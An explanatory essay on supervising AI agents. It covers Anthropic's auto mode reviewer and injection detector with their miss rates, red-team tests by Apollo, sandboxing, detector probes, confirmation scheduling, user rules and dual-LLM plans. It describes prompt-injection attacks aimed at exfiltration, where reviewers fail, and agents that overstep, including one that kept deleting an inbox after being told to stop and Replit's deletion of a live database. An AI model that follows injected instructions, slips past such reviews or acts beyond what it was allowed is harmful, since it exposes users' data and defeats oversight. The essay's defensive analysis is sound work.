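Auto mode checks both what the agent reads and what it does. When the agent fetches a page or opens a file, a detector scans the text before it enters the context. If the text looks like an attempt to redirect the agent, the software still passes it on, but adds a warning to treat it as suspect and keep to the user's request.

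The second check comes just before an action. Searches, file reads and edits inside the project folder skip it. Shell commands, web fetches and most other actions go to a separate model, which first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. The model reasons about the action and makes a final decision only if this first pass flags it.

When the reviewing model blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the software stops the agent and goes back to asking the user. If no user is available, as in a scheduled job, it ends the run.

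A similar system supervising the hotel booking would probably block a message that sent the traveller's card number to an unrelated address. But like Chrome's reviewing model, it would probably allow a booking at the attacker's hotel, because the booking fits the request.

Anthropic published error rates for the action check in March 2026.

| Test set | Error measured | First pass alone | Both passes |
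|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' sessions | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second pass removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% miss rate is the most informative figure because it comes from real mistakes, but it represents only about nine missed actions. With such a small sample, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed.

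In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewing model had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a pull request hasn't necessarily agreed to its overwriting the project's history. Anthropic tried changing the model's instructions but found no fix worth its side effects. Vague requests therefore add risk both by giving the agent more freedom and by giving the reviewer more to mistake for consent.

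None of these sets was mainly a test of prompt injection. Anthropic tuned the reviewing model to catch mistakes and cases where the agent takes too much initiative, reasoning that the reviewer should block a harmful action whatever caused it. The Trajectory Labs tests are better evidence about injection, and no attack in them succeeded with auto mode on. However, Rehberger's attack usually got past the same kind of review.

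### The Apollo tests and the flagged sessions

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic the attacks that had worked. Anthropic then strengthened the reviewing model, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo retested the model on attacks that Anthropic never had access to. The model now caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

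Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Part of that drop comes from attacks Anthropic had already studied, so the result on the unseen set matters more. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, and Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in everyday use.

The company also compared real sessions from May and June 2026, using only those its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to such analysis. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm started at 7 on a scale of 0 to 10, a level that includes deleting rows from a live service's database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

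This comparison can't show that auto mode caused the difference, because users chose their own mode. People may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. Many users of manual approval had also saved broad allow-rules, so some of the harmful actions in their sessions may never have triggered an approval prompt.

The percentages also leave out how often the safety systems flagged a session in each mode. Suppose they flagged one in 1,000 manual sessions and three in 1,000 auto mode sessions. Serious harm would occur in 6.3 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, which reverses the result. The real flagging rates could equally make the advantage of auto mode larger. The gap held at every level of severity, but that doesn't rule out a difference in users or in flagging, since either could affect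 every level.

On October 22, 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps the following week, again on the Pro, Max and Team plans. All of Anthropic's published safety figures for auto mode are for Claude Code. Programmers can undo many mistakes by restoring an earlier version of a file, but people using the other apps can't recall a message or always cancel a booking, so the same miss rate could do more damage there.

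According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a project's own settings file can't switch off Claude Code's permission checks. If the file contains a setting to do so, the session starts with manual approval. This matters for material that users download.

### Does the reviewer share the agent's blind spots?

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* objects that using one language model to guard another is circular, since whatever misleads the agent may mislead the reviewer too. However, the reviewer doesn't have to read the page. In auto mode, the reviewing model receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes everything the tools returned. It also removes the agent's own explanations, so that they can't persuade the reviewer to approve a bad action. If a file contains instructions to send passwords to an outside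 address, the reviewing model never receives the file, but it can still detect that the user didn't ask for the transfer.

The reviewing model also did better on ordinary mistakes, tested on a set of real overreaching actions, when Anthropic left out the agent's explanations and the tools' output. When Anthropic left out the user's messages too, the model missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

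The reply answers only part of the objection. The company accepts that an instruction that takes over the agent could still get a harmful action past the reviewer. Two models can also misread a user's wishes in the same way, even if neither has read anything hostile. And a reviewer that doesn't read the page can't tell where the agent got its information.

Delegation creates another gap. When an agent hands part of a task to a second agent, the second agent treats the instruction as its user's request, so everything it does looks authorised. Auto mode therefore reviews the instruction at handover and the second agent's actions before its results come back. If the later review finds a problem, the software passes on the results with a warning.

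Even the full text of an action may not reveal what it does. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears old build files. A separate file in the project determines what the command deletes, so it can be harmless in one project and destroy the source code in another. The paper's system, Caper, runs each command in a sealed copy of the workspace, records what changes, and lets a reviewing model keep or undo the result.

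Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command ran a tool with hidden harmful behaviour. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the tasks with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. Caper blocked only one of 102 matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. One of the six systems was auto mode, but with an OpenAI model as the reviewer, so its result is not the miss rate of Anthropic's product. Wu and colleagues also let their own reviewer read some of the text that tools return, with a warning not to follow instructions in it, so they lose part of the protection that comes from not reading it.

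Caper works because a computer can restore deleted files. It cuts off the network during the trial run because data can't be recalled once it has been sent. It therefore can't rehearse actions that need the network, such as submitting a hotel's booking form.

### What injection detectors learn

Auto mode's first check depends on distinguishing injected instructions from ordinary text. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (October 2026) examined a common type of detector, a simple classifier that works from the agent's internal states. Developers usually test such detectors by comparing moments when an agent has just read an injected instruction with other moments in the same runs.

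That test was easy to pass for the wrong reasons. A program that used only position in the conversation and text length scored between 0.91 and 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers then ran harder comparisons on six open models and retrained the detectors with matching harmless examples. The table gives the median share of cases the detectors flagged.

| Case | Familiar applications, usual training | Familiar applications, retrained | New applications, usual training | New applications, retrained |
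|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless: same moment without the injected text | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless: notice formatted like an injection | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless: instruction meant for a human reader | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Attack in plain text | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

Retraining removed most of the false alarms, but in applications the detectors hadn't been trained on, it also made them miss many more plain-text attacks at the default setting. With a stricter setting based on normal traffic, the retrained detectors flagged 82% of the attacks that had fooled the agent in new applications, compared with 80% for the usual detectors. Kale and Vishwanath did not test attackers who adapt to the detector, or Anthropic's own detector, which may do better.

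False alarms matter because injected text is rare. If one page in 124,000 contains an injected instruction, as in the web archive, a detector that flags 1% of ordinary pages raises about 1,240 false alarms for every real case. Hotel pages contain many harmless instructions that a detector could flag, such as a request to collect keys before ten. Many false alarms are tolerable if the detector only adds a warning to the agent's context, but asking the traveller about each one would bring back approval fatigue.

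### Fewer confirmations, at better moments

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) calculate when an agent should ask the user for confirmation. Asking after every step wastes time when the agent is right, but asking only at the end can let an early mistake spoil every later step. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes ten steps without an error only about 35% of the time.

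Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step i and the software is considering step j for the next check. The expected time to finish is

T(i, j) = C + P(no error) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at step m) × [D + F + R + V(m − 1)]

Here C is the time to confirm, and V(k) is the shortest expected time to finish from a confirmed step k. If there is an error, the user spends time D finding it and F explaining the correction, and the agent spends R redoing the work. The sum covers steps i + 1 to j, where the first error could be. The software works backwards from the last step and picks the checkpoints that minimize the expected time to finish.

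The researchers compared this schedule with a single confirmation at the end. Forty-eight people supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. The schedule cut the average time per task from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred it. It reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. Each confirmation was also quicker, since people had fewer steps to think about.

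The study shows that well-placed confirmations are less tiresome, but it didn't test whether they stop prompt injection, because the simulated agents made ordinary mistakes and nobody attacked them. The formula would also need to change to protect against attacks. With this formula, checks become less frequent as an agent becomes more accurate, so an agent that is nearly always right on ordinary pages could reach the hostile one between two checks. The formula also assumes that redoing a step repairs the damage, which isn't true of a leaked card number. Zhou and colleagues suggest including losses other than time, and requiring a check before high-stakes actions however accurate the agent is.

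The method also depends on people recognising errors. In a preliminary study with eight people, participants missed an error in two of the hotel-booking trials. The agent had sometimes chosen a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport, and it wasn't clear whether that was wrong. An injected recommendation would be just as hard to call an error.

### Rules written in advance

In Yan's study of 113 people, those who wrote rules blocked fewer excessive actions than those who had to review every action. Rules could avoid the problem of tired reviewers by letting users decide once, before any pressure to continue, but the rule-writers mostly chose "ask", which put the decision off.

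Some participants approved actions they had earlier said they would never allow. Before the simulated day, they had answered questions about several example actions. In 56 cases, a participant had answered "never" but then set an "ask" rule for that kind of action, and in 24 of those cases they approved the action when it came up. A "never" rule would have helped most clearly with private information, where it would have blocked every excessive request without affecting the task, but only 10 of 35 people chose one. For other kinds of action, participants' "never" rules also blocked 11 actions that the task required.

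A third group had an automated reviewer, which allowed eight of the 18 actions and referred ten to the user, including all seven excessive ones. Across the group, users approved 142 of the 308 excessive actions referred to them, so only 53.9% were blocked. Although they had only ten prompts to answer, they approved a slightly larger share of excessive actions than people who had to answer all 18. The difference between this group and the rule-writers was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants had nothing real at stake, which probably made approval easier, but a reviewer that refers actions to users still depends on them to reject the excessive ones.

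Rules also need something outside the model to enforce them. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent started deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox anyway, and continued when told to stop. Software can enforce a rule by sorting tools into categories such as spending or deleting, but the sorting can be wrong. In a simulation with Yan's own software, "never" rules failed to block 14% of the tools they should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others.

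Having a model write the rules doesn't fully solve this either. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites a system whose generated rules left out nearly 30% of the necessary restrictions.

### Plans and fixed plans

A user can also review the agent's plan before the agent starts work. This is particularly useful against prompt injection through web pages, because the user can approve the plan before the agent has opened any pages that could influence the plan.

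Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, mostly at Microsoft, about how they supervise coding agents. Many put effort into plans, questioning the agent's choices and splitting large jobs into small ones, but they rarely watched the agent work. Several then relied on the plan as evidence of what the agent had done, and one said, "I don't care what it does in between." This is risky if the agent can depart from the plan after reading a hostile page, because nobody is checking its work when the injected instruction arrives. Interviews can't show how often this goes wrong.

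Software can close this gap by restricting the agent to the plan. In the design usually called dual-LLM, one component uses the tools to carry out a fixed plan and never receives outside text. A second model reads the pages, but it has no tools and only answers questions about them. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis of such defences, finds that an injected instruction can't add a tool call to a run under this design.

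An injected instruction can still change the information the plan uses. In one of the paper's examples, the plan is to reply to an email. An injected instruction gets the second model to include private notes in its draft, and the system then sends the draft as planned. A stronger version labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted. The surrounding software sets the labels, so the model can't change them. The software can then use them to restrict where untrusted data may go.

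For the traveller, the plan might be to open five hotel pages, collect the price, breakfast terms and noise level from each, choose a hotel and fill in its booking form with a name and dates. A hotel's page couldn't make the agent open the traveller's mailbox, but it could still win the booking with a false claim that its rooms above a nightclub are quiet.

A fixed plan makes the agent less flexible. If a hotel's booking form unexpectedly asks the guest to choose between two kinds of bed, the plan may have no step for it. *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing agents, uses a looser version in which the acting model can keep making decisions but sees only a second model's summary of each page. An injected instruction may have distorted that summary. The second model is also told not to pass on web addresses from untrusted sources, but a booking agent may need one of those addresses to find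 the form.

### Limits on data and outgoing messages

Other limits apply regardless of what the agent is trying to do. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), Claude Code can run commands in a sandbox that restricts access to files and the network. It can write only to the folder where the user started it and that folder's subfolders. Auto mode also has rules that Anthropic calls hard denies, which cover actions the reviewing model is designed never to approve, such as sending a company's code or secrets outside the company. A user who wants to make such a transfer has to leave auto mode or do it themselves.

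A limit of this kind doesn't depend on judging the page, so clever wording can't bypass it if it is properly enforced. Choosing the limit is harder. Michael and Roesner give the example of a product that sends passport details only to recognised airlines. This blocks most theft, but it also stops a customer from booking through a small specialist agency, and it doesn't help a customer who never wants to share passport details. A sandbox has similar drawbacks. Somebody has to configure each new ability, and a task that needs the open web can't be done inside a sealed network.

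People respond to these obstacles by loosening the limits. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* traces the deletion of a live database by Replit's coding agent in July 2025 to a sandbox that gave the agent far more access than the task needed. The paper found no product that reliably tightens limits once the extra access is no longer needed.

Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and looked for three qualities: little work for the user, rules with a precise formal meaning, and enforcement that doesn't depend on a model's judgement. None had all three. Of the 12 that required little work, five had enforcement that didn't depend on a model's judgement and two had formal rules. Only six of the 21 clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. The five commercial agents they tried were better at allowing such changes, but mostly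 offered a choice between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer that users could barely control. In OpenAI's Codex, for example, a user could switch automated review on or off but couldn't turn it on for only some tools.

### What people should still review

Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. It also concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who reads every proposed action carefully. The test with 1,053 testers showed that most people don't, but it is more realistic to expect them to read a few important requests carefully than to read hundreds that way.

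Returning control to the user after repeated blocks doesn't meet this need. It happens only after the reviewing model has objected several times, so if the model mistakes a single harmful action for an authorised one, no person reviews it. For a person to review that action, either the user has to know beforehand that the work is high-stakes and switch to manual approval, or the product has to ask the user before certain actions, whatever the reviewing model decides.

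For a hotel booking, the obvious place for such a question is just before payment, with the traveller's original request shown beside the payee, the amount and the cancellation terms. Some unwanted payments would still get through, since people in Yan's study approved many unrequested purchases even when they could see the price.
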